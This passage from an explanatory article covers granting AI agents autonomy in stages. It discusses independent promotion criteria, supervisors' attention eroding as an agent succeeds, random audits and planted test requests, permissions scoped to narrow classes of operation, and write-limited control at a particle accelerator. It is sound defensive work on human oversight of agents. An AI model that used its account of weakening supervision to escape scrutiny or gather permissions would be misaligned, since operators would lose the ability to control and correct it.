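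It helps to write down the criteria before the trial begins, including the number of operations, the acceptable failure rate and the events that force demotion. Someone whose budget or bonus doesn't depend on the promotion should decide whether the agent has met them. Senior managers can still overrule the result, but they have to do so openly instead of quietly reinterpreting the evidence.

Teams can also justify shorter stages by producing evidence or protection faster, but not by simply declaring a stage complete. For example, they can replay more incidents, give the agent more low-risk operations to perform, or improve the means of undoing its changes.

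### Trust that wears supervision down

Supervision tends to weaken as an agent succeeds, even if nobody decides to reduce it. People already approve most requests with little scrutiny. The Singapore Consensus cites Anthropic's finding that greater autonomy makes casual oversight harder and gives users a reason to do less of it.

A drop in supervisors' attention also distorts the agent's record. Suppose an agent fails on average once in 1,000 operations and performs 3,000 in two months, which gives three expected failures. Supervisors who notice 90 per cent of failures would see about 2.7 on average. If their attention drops and they notice 30 per cent, they would see 0.9. Recorded failures fall by two thirds although the agent hasn't improved, and the team may take this as a reason to supervise it even less.

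Random audits can correct for this. If an engineer thoroughly examines one randomly chosen operation out of each day's 50, the team gets 300 well-checked operations in 300 days. This is slow, but the resulting bound of 1 per cent doesn't depend on anyone's general alertness. A team can also test its supervisors by occasionally inserting a harmless request that they ought to refuse. If the supervisors approve it, the team should discount the agent's clean record and find out why nobody objected.

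### Promoting operations one class at a time

Many of these difficulties become smaller if an operator widens access separately for each class of operation instead of for the agent as a whole. The agent might be allowed to restart services on its own and to propose network changes, but not to delete anything. Its failures at one kind of work are then not hidden in an average that mostly reflects another kind.

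A useful class of actions is narrow. "Restarts" is too broad, because restarting one of ten copies of a web server is very different from restarting the only database. A better class is "restart one copy of a service that has at least three healthy copies, no more than once in ten minutes." A gateway can enforce those limits, and a team can count the restarts. At 20 a day, reaching 300 takes just over two weeks.

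The method stops working for deletions of production databases. A company that deletes one a month would need 25 years to collect 300 clean deletions. Even then, if each mistake loses $2 million, a failure rate of 1 per cent would mean an expected loss of $20,000 per deletion. The company can never build a record that justifies removing the approval, so people have to keep approving these deletions for as long as a mistake would be that expensive.

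Even when a team divides work into classes, individually harmless steps can add up to a harmful sequence, so the team should review combinations whenever it adds a class. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 with ten classes to 190 with 20, so a long list of harmless permissions can come to resemble full access that nobody decided to grant.

### Stopping before full access

An operator can stop before the last stage. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3, and they call the gap between what an agent can do and what it is permitted to do a deliberate choice rather than a deficiency. For each class, a team can estimate what the next stage would add. For example, if an engineer approves a proposed repair within two minutes and the class comes up twice a month, bounded action would save about four minutes a month.

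Keeping an agent at an early stage causes more problems when faults are frequent and people are slow to respond, or when an unfamiliar fault needs a repair that no list of permitted operations includes. In the second case, the agent has to wait for someone with broader rights. A company can prepare for this by letting an administrator grant the agent extra rights for a single incident and withdraw them afterwards. This provides some of the flexibility of full access without making the extra rights permanent.

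At the Advanced Photon Source's particle accelerator, the structure of the control system is a reason to stop widening access at an early stage. The system has a few million channels and no natural divisions, and every experiment at the facility depends on it, so operators can't confine an agent to a small, separate part. Most of what agents do there is read-only. The software checks each write command against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each channel. Agents can control equipment only through well-defined measurement procedures. In one, the agent chooses the settings for an existing beam-measurement routine and runs it, but doesn't write the routine's logic. The software can't yet settle conflicts between two agents trying to adjust the same equipment. Du and colleagues say this hasn't been a practical problem while write access is so limited, but will need a solution before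 autonomy grows.
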